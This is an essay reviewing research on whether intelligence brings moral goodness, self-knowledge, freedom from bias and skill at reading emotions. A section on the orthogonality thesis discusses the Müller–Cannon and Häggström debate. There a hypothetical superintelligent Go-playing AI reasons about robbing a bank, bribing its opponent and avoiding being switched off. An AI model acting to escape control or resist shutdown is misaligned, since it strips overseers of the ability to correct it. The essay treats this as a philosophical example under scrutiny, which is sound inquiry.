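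Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld's (2016) meta-analysis, *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, has much more data, from 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Psychopathy correlated at .16 with unusual answers to dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others, and at .10 with less developed moral reasoning, which researchers score from the reasons people give or prefer. The .16 correlation is equivalent to a difference of about a third of a standard deviation between two equal-sized groups, which a study as small as the Dutch one would usually miss. Results varied between studies, and in one of them psychopathic people scored higher on moral reasoning than others.

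These small correlations might hide larger differences. *Rational, emotional, or both?* reports that different components of psychopathy predict opposite decisions in such dilemmas, so their effects could partly cancel out in a total score. Sacrificial dilemmas are also a strange test of moral understanding, because philosophers who have studied them for decades disagree about whether to push the man off the footbridge. Someone who gives an unusual answer may still understand the problem.

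Later studies separated questions that earlier ones had combined. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* found that people with high levels of these traits differed from others in what they chose to do but not in their judgments of right and wrong, as an externalist would expect. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a 2024 review, describes a study that asked some Americans whether they themselves found an action acceptable and others whether society would. If psychopathic people only misunderstood society's rules, their traits should have predicted both kinds of answer equally well. The results suggested that they both understand the rules less well and personally accept them less.

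Internalists reply that psychopathic people can recite moral rules without understanding them, much as a man blind from birth can learn that tomatoes are red. The philosopher Neil Levy, whom Marshall and her colleagues quote, argues that psychopaths lack the moral knowledge that responsibility requires. Some evidence supports this. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* found abnormal judgements about causing emotional distress, which the standard dilemmas do not isolate. The Psychonomic Society's *We need to talk about Kevin (and psychopathy)* describes a study in which Fede and colleagues scanned the brains of about 250 imprisoned men. In men high in psychopathy, the brain's responses to wrong acts and to acts that were not wrong differed less. The scans do not show that these men failed to understand the difference, because people who understood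 it but did not care might show the same pattern.

The reply does not save the argument that intelligence leads to goodness. If moral understanding consists of knowing which acts are wrong and being able to explain why, many psychopathic offenders seem to have most of it, and it does not restrain them. If it also includes being moved by someone else's fear, it may well restrain anyone who has it. But psychopathic people would then lack something largely emotional, which IQ tests do not measure. Internalism would be true, but a brilliant person could still be cruel because they lacked this feeling.

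### When other motives win

People who are moved by their moral judgements may still act against them, as most people know from experience. The online essay on moral realism concedes that believing something is wrong may give only some motivation, which other motives could outweigh. Bentham's Bulldog uses the same point to explain clever psychopaths, arguing that it takes a difficult argument to see that other people's pain matters as much as one's own, and that people, unlike a fully rational AI, often fail to do what they have most reason to do. This may protect the claim that ideally rational agents act on their understanding of right and wrong, but it weakens the same claim about human beings.

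Professors of ethics should be a good test, since they spend their working lives reasoning about right and wrong. In a 2014 study, Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust surveyed 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other fields about matters such as voting, giving to charity, keeping in touch with their mothers and answering students' emails. For some of these, they also checked what people did, for example by sending the emails themselves. The ethicists held stricter views on some questions, but they did not behave clearly better than both other groups on any question.

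The gap between moral views and behavior is clearest for eating meat. About 60% of the ethicists rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 45% of the other philosophers and 19% of the other professors. Yet 37% of the ethicists said they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 33% of the other philosophers and 45% of the other professors. In an earlier study, Schwitzgebel found that ethics books were more likely to be missing from academic libraries than comparable philosophy books. Among obscure recent titles, which mainly specialists borrow, the ethics books were about 50% more likely to be missing. This is weak evidence, because no one knows who took the books.

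Professors in all three groups are presumably well above average in intelligence, so these comparisons test the effect of specialising in ethics, not of intelligence. Some people may take up ethics because they find it hard to be good, which would hide any benefit of studying it. Still, if careful moral reasoning had a large effect on conduct, it should have shown up somewhere in the surveys.

A later experiment did find an effect. Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Singer (2020) assigned 1,332 university students to classes on either the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of charitable giving. Each group read a philosophical article and discussed it for 50 minutes. Campus receipts were available for 495 of the students. Among those who studied meat, the share of larger purchases containing meat fell from 52% to 45%, while it stayed at 52% in the other group. The researchers could not tell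 which part of the teaching had worked. An optional video went with the article, so the students' feelings about animals may have changed what they bought. Still, the result suggests that moral teaching can affect what people do.

### Intelligence that questions its own goals

Müller and Cannon think that the orthogonality thesis depends on too narrow an idea of intelligence. They accept that instrumental intelligence, the skill of finding means to an end that Bostrom has in mind, could serve any goal. But they think the general intelligence people have also includes the ability to ask whether a goal is worth pursuing. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who must keep deciding which battles matter and may give one up to win the war. Similarly, an adult playing chess with a small child may realise that the point is for both to enjoy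 it, and let the child win.

They criticize the argument that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity. They think its prediction that AI will escape human control relies on general intelligence, while its claim that the AI could have any goal relies on instrumental intelligence. They imagine a superintelligent Go player that works out that it could win by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent, and that it cannot win if someone switches it off. It seems arbitrary to them that such a machine could have these thoughts but never think that some things matter more than winning at Go.

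In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies that all intelligence is instrumental. A superintelligent AI could reflect on its goals, but it could judge them only by those same goals. A paperclip maximiser considering whether to protect ecosystems instead would judge each option by how many paperclips it led to, and would usually keep its goal. The Go player could consider the idea that killing everyone is bad, just as it could consider whether the moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", it would correctly reject both ideas.

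Häggström suggests that people are more flexible about their goals than a single-minded AI, partly because they are unsure what they want. He compares such an AI to a drug addict who robs his mother to pay for his next dose. Another explanation is that most people want many things at once. A man who is proud of his ruthlessness at work may also love his daughter, and if she is ashamed of him, he has a reason of his own to change. People can therefore judge one goal by another without any standard outside all their goals. But this kind of reflection gives someone no reason to be kind if nothing he cares about depends on his being kind, however well he reasons.

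Häggström admits that his reply assumes stable final goals are possible, and that it would be undermined if there were an objectively true morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn it, and knowing it compelled the agent to obey. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical of it but does not rule it out.

He also describes a middle possibility, close to Taylor's oblique view, in which reflection leads an agent to one of several stable sets of goals, depending on its starting point. Two equally intelligent people could then think hard about how to live, and one might become more generous while the other became more comfortable with his selfishness.

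## Whether intelligent people know their own abilities and character

People deciding how to live need some idea of what they are already like. A selfish man who believes he is generous will see no need to become less selfish, however well he reasons.

Self-knowledge covers a person's abilities, his character and how he comes across to others, and someone can be right about one and wrong about another. A barrister may know how good he is in court, believe wrongly that he is patient, and have no idea that his clerks dread him. Researchers check beliefs about ability against test scores, exam marks or supervisors' ratings. Character has no test with right answers, so they compare people's descriptions of themselves with their observed behaviour or with the opinions of those who know them. To learn whether someone knows how he comes across, they can compare what he predicts others will say about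 him with what they actually say.

### Estimates of one's own intelligence

In a typical study of self-estimated intelligence, people rate their own intelligence, often by answering a single question, and take a standard test. *How Smart Do You Think You Are?* (Freund and Kasten, 2011) pooled 154 correlations from 41 such studies and found an average of .33. The samples total 22,256 people, but some people are counted more than once because many studies tested several abilities. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2024), an updated meta-analysis of 115 samples with 36,833 people, found a correlation of .30. It also tested almost 5,000 other ways of selecting and analysing the data, and 96% of them gave a significant positive correlation.

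A correlation of this size means people have only a rough idea of their own intelligence. If we guessed that everyone had an IQ of 100, our typical error would be 15 points. Freund and Kasten calculate that even the best guesses based on people's self-ratings would have a typical error of about 14 points. A good IQ test has a typical error of less than 5 points. If self-ratings and IQ both follow bell curves, about a quarter of people with an IQ of 130 rate their own intelligence lower than the average person rates theirs.

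In both meta-analyses, people estimated their numerical ability clearly more accurately than their general intelligence, perhaps because they soon find out whether they got everyday arithmetic right, as when they split a restaurant bill.

*Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?* (Zell and Krizan, 2014) combined 22 meta-analyses on many kinds of ability and found an average correlation of .29 between self-rated and actual ability. The meta-analyses covered more than 330,000 people, according to Iowa State University (2014), where Krizan worked, though some samples may overlap.

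| Ability | Correlation between self-rating and performance |
|---|---|
| Competence in a language | .63 |
| Intelligence | .33 |
| Academic ability | .33 |
| Sport | .31 |
| Skills at work | .26 |
| Medical skills | .22 |
| Memory | .15 |
| Reading nonverbal cues | .09 |

Zell and Krizan attribute the highest and lowest figures to differences in feedback. Someone learning a language constantly finds out whether others understand him, but someone who takes a stranger for a liar rarely learns whether he was right. This is plausible, but the two figures each come from a single meta-analysis, and language tests may also be easier to score objectively. The low figure for nonverbal cues suggests that people who read others badly usually do not know it, which matters for tact.

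These correlations measure how well people in general can rank themselves. They do not show whether people rate themselves too highly, because the correlation would be perfect even if everyone overestimated their IQ by exactly 20 points. They also do not show whether intelligent people judge themselves more accurately than less intelligent people do.

*Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* found that university students estimated their own abilities more accurately than the general population, which hints that intelligent people may know their abilities better. Correlations were about .08 higher for students after allowing for other differences between studies. The researchers were surprised, because Freund and Kasten had found no significant difference between students and other people. Students are more intelligent than average, but they also get marks several times a year and often have experience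 of psychological tests. The researchers think experience and feedback are the more likely explanation, but their data cannot separate these from intelligence.

### The Dunning-Kruger graph

The best-known evidence that able people judge themselves better comes from *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999), by the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning. They gave students tests of logic, grammar and humour and asked them to estimate how they had done compared with other students. They divided the students into four equal groups by score and plotted each group's average estimate beside its average result.

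PsyPost's *Everything you thought you knew about the Dunning-Kruger effect might be wrong* (2023) reports that the lowest-scoring quarter of participants thought they had done better than 62% of their peers, when they had done better than only 12.5%. The highest-scoring quarter slightly underestimated themselves.

Kruger and Dunning thought that unskilled people carry a double burden. Someone who does not know the rules of grammar will make mistakes and, for the same reason, fail to notice them. According to *No strong support for a Dunning–Kruger effect in creativity*, they had a different explanation for the top group, that skilled people wrongly assume others have done as well as they have. If the double burden applied to intelligence in general, self-knowledge about ability would rise with IQ.

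But the same graph can appear even if nobody has better insight than anyone else. When two measures are imperfectly correlated, people who are extreme on one are on average less extreme on the other, which statisticians call regression to the mean. People with very low or very high scores will therefore tend to give estimates closer to the average than their scores are. Most people also think they are above average, which raises estimates overall and makes the errors larger for low scorers and smaller for high scorers.

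Suppose that self-estimates correlate with IQ at .3, that they vary as widely as IQ does, and that the average person thinks his IQ is 107. The average self-estimate at any IQ is then 107 + 0.3 × (IQ − 100). Suppose also that the spread of individual estimates around this average is the same at every IQ.

| Actual IQ | Average self-estimate | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 101 | +21 |
| 90 | 104 | +14 |
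| 100 | 107 | +7 |
| 110 | 110 | 0 |
| 120 | 113 | −7 |

The least intelligent people overestimate themselves most and the most intelligent slightly underestimate themselves, as in the 1999 graph. But a single rule produced all these estimates, with the same amount of random error for everyone. An article in Fortune (2023) describes a more extreme demonstration, in which the same pattern appeared among 1,154 fictional people who had no self-knowledge, because their test scores and self-ratings were both random.

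Limits on the scores can have a similar effect. A student who answers every question correctly cannot overestimate his score, as the blog Replication Index points out, and one who answers none correctly cannot underestimate it. *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect* (Magnus and Peresetsky, 2022) proposes that a statistical model that includes such limits can fully explain the effect.

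The errors in the table would still matter to the people who made them. A man with an IQ of 80 who thinks it is 101 may train for a job he cannot do, whatever the reason for his mistake. The statistical objection concerns whether the pattern shows that intelligent people judge their own ability better. A woman with an IQ of 110 who thinks she is a little above average is right, but most people think that about themselves, so she might have thought it whatever her IQ.

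Part of the gap may also come from chance variation in test scores. Someone who slept badly may score unusually low but reasonably rate himself by his usual performance. Kruger and Dunning replied to this objection in 2002 by correcting for the unreliability of their tests, and Freund and Kasten note that this did not completely remove the pattern.

Two of the original experiments are also hard to explain by regression alone, according to *Unattractive people are unaware of their (un)attractiveness*. In one, students who had done badly on logic puzzles judged their results more accurately after a short lesson in logic. This is good evidence that knowing a subject helps people see their mistakes in it. But people can learn this skill in minutes, and someone with a high IQ may still be a beginner at logic, cookery or bringing up children.

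### Newer tests of the effect

Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact*, looked for signs of the effect that regression to the mean and general optimism would not produce. If less intelligent people were worse at judging their own intelligence, their self-estimates should scatter more widely around the line that best fits the data, and the line should probably curve. They found neither pattern in a sample of 929 people. The size of people's errors around the line correlated with IQ at only −.05, so intelligent people seemed to be no better at estimating their intelligence than anyone else.

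The philosopher Avram Hiller thinks the way the researchers converted people's answers into IQs may have hidden the effect. Participants compared themselves with other people by marking one of 25 boxes, which the researchers converted into IQs from 40 to 160 in steps of five. Box 20 became an IQ of 135, which only about 1% of people reach. In *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski*, Hiller (2023) argues that someone who marks box 20 more likely means that he is brighter than about 80% of people, an IQ of about 112. Similarly, box 10 became an IQ of 85 when the person probably meant about 96. If he is right, the conversion exaggerated the errors of intelligent people and concealed some of the overconfidence of less intelligent people. The objection is serious, but Hiller did not reanalyse the data, and he admits that he has not tested his assumption about what people meant by their answers.

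Later results conflict. Adamecz, Ilieva and Shure (2025), in *Revisiting the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, used data on British people whom researchers had followed since birth. They combined 18 ability tests taken at ages 5, 10 and 16, and compared the result with how clever and how good at school the children had thought they were at 10 and 16. They found a Dunning-Kruger effect. Boys tended to rate themselves more highly than girls of the same ability did, but the effect did not differ between the sexes. Because the study combined so many tests, a single bad day mattered much less than in earlier studies. But children's views of how clever they are may depend heavily on what their teachers tell them, so the finding may not apply to adults.

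Clearer Thinking, which runs psychological studies online, applied both of the newer tests to its own data and also found the effect, though it doubted whether all the results should count as a true Dunning-Kruger effect. It cites later work by Gignac suggesting that the effect may exist only at very low IQs. Studies in other fields have found less support for the effect. *No strong support for a Dunning–Kruger effect in creativity* is one example, and PsyPost's *Study finds little evidence of the Dunning-Kruger effect in political knowledge* describes eleven semesters of data in which students were not overconfident overall about how much they knew.

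The effect may well be real in some populations and for some skills. But if it exists only at very low IQs, it gives no reason to expect someone with an IQ of 140 to know himself better than someone with an IQ of 110. And the highest scorers in the 1999 graph tended to underestimate themselves.

*Confidence biases and learning among intuitive Bayesians* (2017) offers another explanation, based on difficulty. People tend to be overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones, and the same task is harder for a less able person. If this is right, very intelligent people should also be overconfident when they attempt something they find hard, for example when a physicist starts giving opinions on economics. The paper also cites a study by Miller and Geraci in which weak students overestimated their results more than strong students did but were less sure of their estimates. The weak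 students therefore seem to have had some idea that they did not know how well they had done.

### Character as oneself and others see it

We can judge how well someone knows his own character only by comparing his opinion with something else. In the National Humanities Center's *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (2010), the psychologist Simine Vazire describes comparing the accuracy of people's views of themselves with that of their friends' and families' views of them. She expects people to know themselves best on traits that others cannot easily see, such as how much they worry, but others to know them better on traits that people strongly want to have or to lack, because wishes and fears distort people's views of themselves.

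Vazire (2010) tested these predictions in *Who Knows What About a Person?*, and the results supported them. People judged their own neuroticism (the tendency to feel anxious, sad or upset) better than others did, but others were better judges of highly desirable traits. In an article for the Association for Psychological Science, she writes that some people overrated their own intelligence and beauty while others underrated theirs, so self-ratings had almost no relationship to reality. Those close to them gave generous ratings, often higher than the self-ratings, but still rated the smartest and most beautiful people highest.

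This is too pessimistic about intelligence, since the much larger meta-analyses found that people's self-ratings correlate with their test scores at about .3. The comparison with other people is more informative. If people were simply vain, they would all rate themselves too high, but still in roughly the right order. Vazire found that some people overrate themselves and others underrate themselves, which implies that a modest person may know himself no better than a boastful one.

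Vazire and Carlson describe people's views of their own personalities as largely accurate but with important gaps. In a project report that draws on several of her papers, Vazire concludes that people know themselves about as well as others know them, but no better. In one of those papers, *Knowing Me, Knowing You*, Vazire and Mehl compared people's ratings of themselves, and others' ratings of them, with how the people being rated behaved in daily life. They also documented how strongly most people believe they are the best experts on themselves.

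Nearly everyone wants to be kind, honest and fair. If Vazire is right, people therefore judge themselves least reliably on the traits that matter most to good conduct. We have good reason to believe a man who says he worries a lot, but his wife is a better judge of whether he is considerate.

In a reply to comments on her essay, published by the National Humanities Center, Vazire notes that strangers and even friends find it hard to detect traits that are both hidden and unflattering, such as insecurity. She thinks the people very close to someone are probably the best judges of these traits. But a wife may never see how her husband treats his junior staff, and friends may be biased because people mostly choose friends who like them.

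### From ability to character

Vazire's model predicts which traits people know well, but it doesn't predict who has better self-knowledge or whether intelligence helps. Zell and Krizan suggested that future studies examine whether some people have better self-knowledge in general, and whether intelligence is one of the reasons.

A direct test would measure people's IQs, collect descriptions of their characters from themselves and from several people who know them well, and check whether the descriptions match more closely among those with higher IQs. A closer match would not prove greater insight, because intelligent people may read questionnaires more carefully or have more perceptive friends. A hypocrite who has fooled both himself and his friends would also agree with them. Records of behaviour would help, because researchers could compare his friends' opinion of his honesty with how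 often he lied.

According to *Accurate Self-Knowledge*, a W. W. Norton textbook chapter, self-knowledge requires a person to do or feel things that reveal what he is like, notice them, and interpret them correctly. An intelligent person should be better at interpretation, for example at seeing that quarrels with three colleagues had the same cause. But he also has to notice that he caused offence and be willing to accept an unwelcome explanation. Like other people, he may overlook biases in himself that he would easily see in someone else.

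He may also get very little honest feedback to interpret. Zell and Krizan point out that people praise each other freely and usually take the praise they receive as a true sign of their ability. The problem is probably worse for character. A clerk who gets a sum wrong will usually be told, but if he bores or belittles his colleagues, he may notice only that they avoid him. Intelligence often helps people reach senior positions, where those around them may have even stronger reasons to keep quiet.

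The fact that someone judges their abilities accurately is weak evidence that they understand their own character. Intelligent people are at best slightly better than others at judging their own intelligence, even though schools and employers regularly give them information about it. They get much less information about their kindness or honesty, and they have more reason to deceive themselves about those traits. A student who overrates her ability in physics will find out from her exam results, but she could finish her education without anyone telling her that she is unkind.

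## Whether intelligent people notice their own biases

A person whom nobody criticises could still discover his faults by noticing when his own thinking is unfair. Two biases make this difficult. The bias blind spot is the tendency to see bias more readily in other people than in oneself. Myside bias is the tendency to judge evidence and arguments by whether they favour one's own side. A father shows myside bias if he believes his daughter's account of a playground fight more easily than he would believe another child's. He also has a blind spot if he notices this in other parents but not in himself.

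Both differ from ordinary reasoning errors, which intelligence does reduce. In one problem, people read about Linda, who cares about discrimination and social justice, and judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a feminist bank teller. Many choose the second, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Stanovich and Toplak, in *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement* (2023), report that in their early studies almost every bias of this general kind was related to intelligence.

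The advantage depends partly on whether people can tell what a problem is testing. Suppose a researcher asks whether this argument is valid: all things that are smoked are good for the health, cigarettes are smoked, so cigarettes are good for the health. It is valid, although the first premise is absurd. When the instructions tell people to ignore what they know about the world, more intelligent people do so better. The British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss* reports that intelligence helps much less with several classic biases when each person sees only one version of a problem and can't compare it with another. But the Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Sense* goes too far when it describes the most intelligent volunteers as just as irrational as the rest.

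### The bias blind spot

In 2012 Richard West, Russell Meserve and Stanovich published two studies of the blind spot. In the first, they described classic biases to 482 undergraduates and asked how prone they and other students were to each one. The students tended to think others were more prone than themselves. Those who scored higher on tests of ability and reflective thinking had, if anything, slightly larger blind spots.

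The size of a student's blind spot was generally unrelated to how well they did on the bias problems. Students who thought they were unusually free of bias were therefore, on the whole, no freer of it than the others. This is evidence against the possibility that the able students were simply right about themselves, even though intelligent people do make fewer errors of most kinds.

The New Yorker reported these results under the headline "Why smart people are stupid". The LessWrong forum post *the new yorker article on cognitive biases* points out that West and his colleagues had described intelligent people as less prone to most biases. Intelligence did not reduce the belief that other people are the biased ones.

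The usual explanation is that people look for bias by examining their own thoughts, where they find reasons but no sign of prejudice, because bias often works without their awareness. *Developing the Bias Blind Spot* found the same pattern in children as young as seven, about the age when they begin to understand that people can be biased. If this explanation is right, intelligence shouldn't help much, because clever people can't observe their unconscious thinking any better than anyone else can.

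Scientific training does not seem to remove the blind spot either. Scientists surveyed in *Biases in ecological research* thought their own studies had a much lower risk of bias than other studies in their field. The difference was twice as large among senior scientists as among early-career scientists. Some senior scientists may have learned to avoid bias, but the survey did not independently check their work.

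### Myside bias

Stanovich, West and Maggie Toplak reviewed the evidence on myside bias and intelligence in 2013. In one of their experiments, American students read that a German car was eight times more likely than a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash. About 78% thought the United States should ban it. Other students read that the Ford Explorer, an American car, had the same record and that Germany was considering a ban. Only 51% of them thought Germany should ban it. Students above the median in cognitive ability were just as biased as those below it.

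The same group examined 15 questions on which people's circumstances influenced their opinions. Smokers, for example, were less willing than others to accept that second-hand smoke is harmful. The bias was no smaller among the more able students on any of the 15 questions. Earlier research by David Perkins found that intelligent people can think of more arguments about a disputed issue, but that the extra arguments mostly support their own view.

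Most of these participants were university students, whose IQs vary less than the general public's, and this makes any correlation with IQ look weaker. The narrower range probably does not explain correlations close to zero. If students' IQs vary two-thirds as much as the general public's, a correlation of .30 in the public would still be about .21 among students.

A professed willingness to change one's mind doesn't seem to help either. Questionnaires on actively open-minded thinking measure, for example, whether people think they should consider evidence against their beliefs. Stanovich and Toplak found that high scorers did better on all 20 parts of a broad test of rational thinking, yet showed no less myside bias. The 2025 editorial *Metareasoning* treats this as an unsolved puzzle. One possibility is that even open-minded people fail to notice when another view is available.

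A person's bias may vary with the subject. A judge who is fair in court, for example, may be unfair about her sister. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* (2025) suggests this possibility. It found in two studies that myside bias affected which false claims people believed, but that this bias was not reliably related to any of 15 individual differences, including the habit of checking one's first answer.

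### Numbers that threaten one's politics

It would be worse if intelligence actually increased myside bias. The best-known evidence that it can comes from Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*. They gave 1,111 American adults a test of numeracy, which is the ability and inclination to reason with numbers, and then showed each of them a table of invented results. Some of the tables were about a skin cream and others about a ban on carrying concealed handguns. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data*, give the figures for one version:

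| | Crime increased | Crime decreased | Share with a decrease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with a ban | 223 | 75 | 25% |
| Cities without a ban | 107 | 21 | 16% |

Participants did not see the last column. Anyone who compares 223 with 75 or with 107 will conclude that the ban increased crime. The right method is to compare the proportions in the two rows, which shows that cities with a ban were more likely to see crime fall. In another version, the researchers swapped the column headings, so the correct answer was that the ban increased crime.

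Most participants (59%) got the problem wrong. When the table was about a skin cream, highly numerate people did much better than others, whatever their politics. When it was about a gun ban, they did much better only if the correct answer suited their politics. Highly numerate conservative Republicans were 21 percentage points more likely than less numerate ones to read the table correctly when it showed that the ban increased crime, but only 3 points more likely when it showed that the ban reduced crime. Among liberal Democrats, the difference was 32 points when the table showed that the ban reduced crime and 11 points when it showed that the ban increased crime.

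As a result, politics made more difference to numerate people. Among them, those who welcomed the correct answer were 45 percentage points more likely to find it than those who did not, compared with 25 points among the less numerate. Numerate people lost most of their usual advantage when a table's correct answer was unwelcome, though they still read it no worse than other people did.

Kahan and his colleagues think numerate people checked their answers selectively. They accepted the quick answer when it pleased them, but looked harder and found the mistake when it didn't. The researchers also argue that this can make sense for the individual. One voter's opinion about guns has almost no effect on crime, but he may lose his friends if they all disagree with him. Intelligence would then help people defend whichever conclusion they already favor.

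This explanation fits the results, but the results were imprecise. The 20-point difference (45 versus 25) had a margin of error of 16 points, so the true difference could have been as small as 4 points.

*No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) repeated the experiment with a representative sample of 2,355 Americans and five topics, including gun control and immigration. People were 9.3 points more likely to read a table correctly when the answer suited their politics. Numeracy helped people read the tables equally well whether or not the answer suited their politics. On gun control, the topic of the original experiment, the bias was clear among the less numerate and close to zero among the more numerate, but the difference between the two groups could have been due to chance.

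Of the ten earlier attempts that Stagnaro and colleagues list, one succeeded, in Australia, six failed and three had mixed results. They count *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, by Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, as a failure, although it reproduced a motivated numeracy effect. It did not find that numerate people were more polarised. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* found no political bias when 1,114 people read tables about masks, vaccines and other pandemic topics. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, a philosophical paper, calls the science "hardly settled".

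Some of the conflict may come from confusing political loyalty with prior belief. A Democrat may misread a table because she wants to agree with other Democrats, or because she already believes, perhaps for good reasons, that gun bans reduce crime. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand point out in *Rethinking the Link Between Cognitive Sophistication and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2021) that experiments often fail to separate the two. Yu and Opfer tested 1,000 Americans and found Kahan's pattern when they grouped people by their earlier opinion of gun control, but not when they grouped them by political identity. Stagnaro and colleagues did not find it with either grouping.

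Yu and Opfer also found that showing the same numbers as shaded lines, which made the proportions easy to see, raised accuracy by 75%. Much of the error therefore seems to come from how hard the table is to interpret. The firmest result is that people at all levels of numeracy read political data somewhat better when they like the answer. The evidence that this bias grows with numeracy is now weak.

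### Better reasoners are more accurate

Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Why Do People Fall for Fake News*, conclude that in many and perhaps most cases reasoning leads people towards accurate beliefs, even on political subjects. This counts against the view that people mainly use skill in argument to defend conclusions they already hold, because if they did, better reasoners should not hold more accurate beliefs.

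Marin, Lindeman and Svedholm-Häkkinen (2024), in *Susceptibility to poor arguments*, asked 1,325 Finns to rate 50 fallacies on controversial topics. One was that the world should not use more nuclear power because it is unnatural to split atomic nuclei by force. People accepted fewer fallacies if they did well on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers (a correlation of −.29) or understood scientific reasoning (−.39).

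This improvement was one-sided on at least one topic, genetically modified food. People who resisted tempting answers were better at rejecting bad arguments against it (−.31), but no better at rejecting bad arguments for it (.01). That could happen if reflective people already tended to favour such food and examined the arguments against it more carefully.

A person can be more accurate than someone else and just as biased. Suppose a woman reads 50% of tables correctly when the answer suits her politics and 41% when it doesn't, while her more numerate brother reads 70% and 61% correctly. He is right more often in both cases, but the gap is nine points for each of them, so his politics affect him just as much. He may also be harder to correct, because he knows he is usually right.

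The experiments were mostly about public affairs, and people have far more at stake when they judge their own conduct. A man deciding whether he was cruel to his wife has no table of data to check, and the two of them may be the only witnesses. If he is intelligent but has no less myside bias than other people, he may find better arguments that he wasn't cruel without being any quicker to consider that he was.

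### Rationality and wisdom

Stanovich concludes that rationality is separate from intelligence. He defines rationality as having suitable goals, acting well given one's goals and beliefs, and holding beliefs that fit the evidence. IQ tests measure whether people can reason carefully when a question plainly requires it, but rationality also includes doing so unprompted. For example, someone who can define a control group may still trust a friend's story about a miracle cure.

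Stanovich, West and Toplak developed a 20-part test of rational thinking that covers topics such as probability and overconfidence. In their book *The Rationality Quotient* (2016), they report that total scores correlate at about .7 with cognitive ability. If both follow bell curves, only about one in forty people with an IQ of 130 would score below average on the test. The case for separating intelligence from rationality is therefore much stronger for myside bias than for rational thinking as a whole. The test does not assess whether people's goals are good, although Stanovich's definition of rationality includes having suitable goals.

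Critics also doubt how well researchers can measure bias. *Overemphasized “g”* argues that researchers must first show that their bias measures are reliable and correlate with one another, as the parts of an IQ test do. If the true correlation between IQ and myside bias were −.30, and the IQ test had a reliability of .90 and the bias measure .20, researchers would observe a correlation of only about −.13. They could therefore have missed a small benefit of intelligence.

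The psychologist Igor Grossmann studies what he calls wise reasoning. He and his colleagues asked people to discuss social conflicts, such as those in letters to an advice column, and rated whether they admitted the limits of their knowledge, considered other points of view, recognized that things might change and looked for a compromise. The ratings were only weakly related to intelligence. In a 2013 study of American adults, people who reasoned more wisely tended to have better relationships and be more satisfied with their lives, even after allowing for verbal ability, while intelligence was unrelated to well-being.

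These ratings partly reflect the researchers' view of wisdom. Compromise is not always wise, for example when one side is a bully. People may also talk sensibly about a stranger's quarrel but behave badly in their own. Grossmann's later work found that the same person's reasoning varies considerably between situations.

In experiments that Grossmann and Ethan Kross published in 2014, people in long-term relationships reasoned more wisely about a friend whose partner had been unfaithful than about their own partner's infidelity. The difference disappeared when they thought about their own case as an outsider would. The participants only imagined the infidelity, however, and someone who has really been betrayed may find it much harder to take an outsider's view.

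## Intelligence, reading other people and tact

Someone who misses his own biases may still be good at noticing what other people feel. But tact takes more than noticing. Suppose a man's colleague has just missed out on a promotion. To be tactful, he has to notice that she is upset even though she is smiling. He also has to know what would hurt or help her, for instance that she would hate to discuss it in front of the team. Then he has to choose to act on this knowledge and not joke about the promotion.

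Greater intelligence could help him with perceiving and knowing, because he can be right or wrong about both, but his choice depends on what he wants. If he makes the joke, his colleague may not be able to tell whether he was obtuse or unkind, because she sees only the result.

### Perceiving what people feel

Researchers usually test this skill by showing people photographs or short recordings of others and asking what those others feel. In 2011 Nora Murphy and Judith Hall pooled 38 samples, totalling 2,988 people, who had taken both an intelligence test and a test of accuracy in judging others. The average correlation between the two was .19. Schlegel, Witmer and Rammsayer (2017) report in *Intelligence and Sensory Sensitivity as Predictors of Emotion Recognition Ability* that the correlation was .22 in the 11 samples that dealt with recognising emotions, and that most of those studies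 date from the 1970s or earlier, before today's tests existed.

In Switzerland, 214 young adults took a newer test of emotion recognition. Each of its 42 clips lasts less than four seconds and shows an actor expressing one of 14 emotions while speaking an invented language. Scores correlated at .26 with scores on a test of abstract reasoning. People who were better at telling which of two flashes of light lasted longer also tended to recognise more emotions (a correlation of .23), so part of the skill may simply be sharp perception.

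Murphy and Hall later worked with Schlegel, Palese and others on a larger study, *A meta-analysis of the relationship between emotion recognition ability and intelligence* (2020), which covered 133 samples and again found a correlation of .19. Acquired knowledge, abstract reasoning, memory and mental speed all had similar correlations with emotion recognition. The correlation was larger for tests that combined face, voice and body than for tests with still pictures, so studies that use photographs may understate how much intelligence helps in real encounters.

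A correlation of .19 is still small. If both traits follow bell curves, about 35% of people with an IQ of 130 read emotions worse than the average person.

Intelligence seems to keep helping people recognise emotions even at very high IQs. *Emotion Perception in Members of Norwegian Mensa* (Egeland, 2019) tested whether the advantage levels off, comparing 63 people at a national Mensa meeting with 101 students and office workers. They watched 22 clips of moving dots that traced a walking person, and judged whether the walker was angry, happy, sad, afraid or neutral. The Mensa members scored about 0.4 standard deviations higher, which is roughly what a steady correlation of .2 between IQ and emotion recognition predicts for people 30 IQ points above average. The difference was clearest for anger, which was also the hardest emotion to recognise.

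Egeland also looked for a subgroup of Mensa members who were unusually bad at the task, since some researchers think very high intelligence brings a greater risk of autism. He found no sign of one. But people who go to Mensa meetings may be more sociable than other clever people, and Egeland did not measure anyone's IQ.

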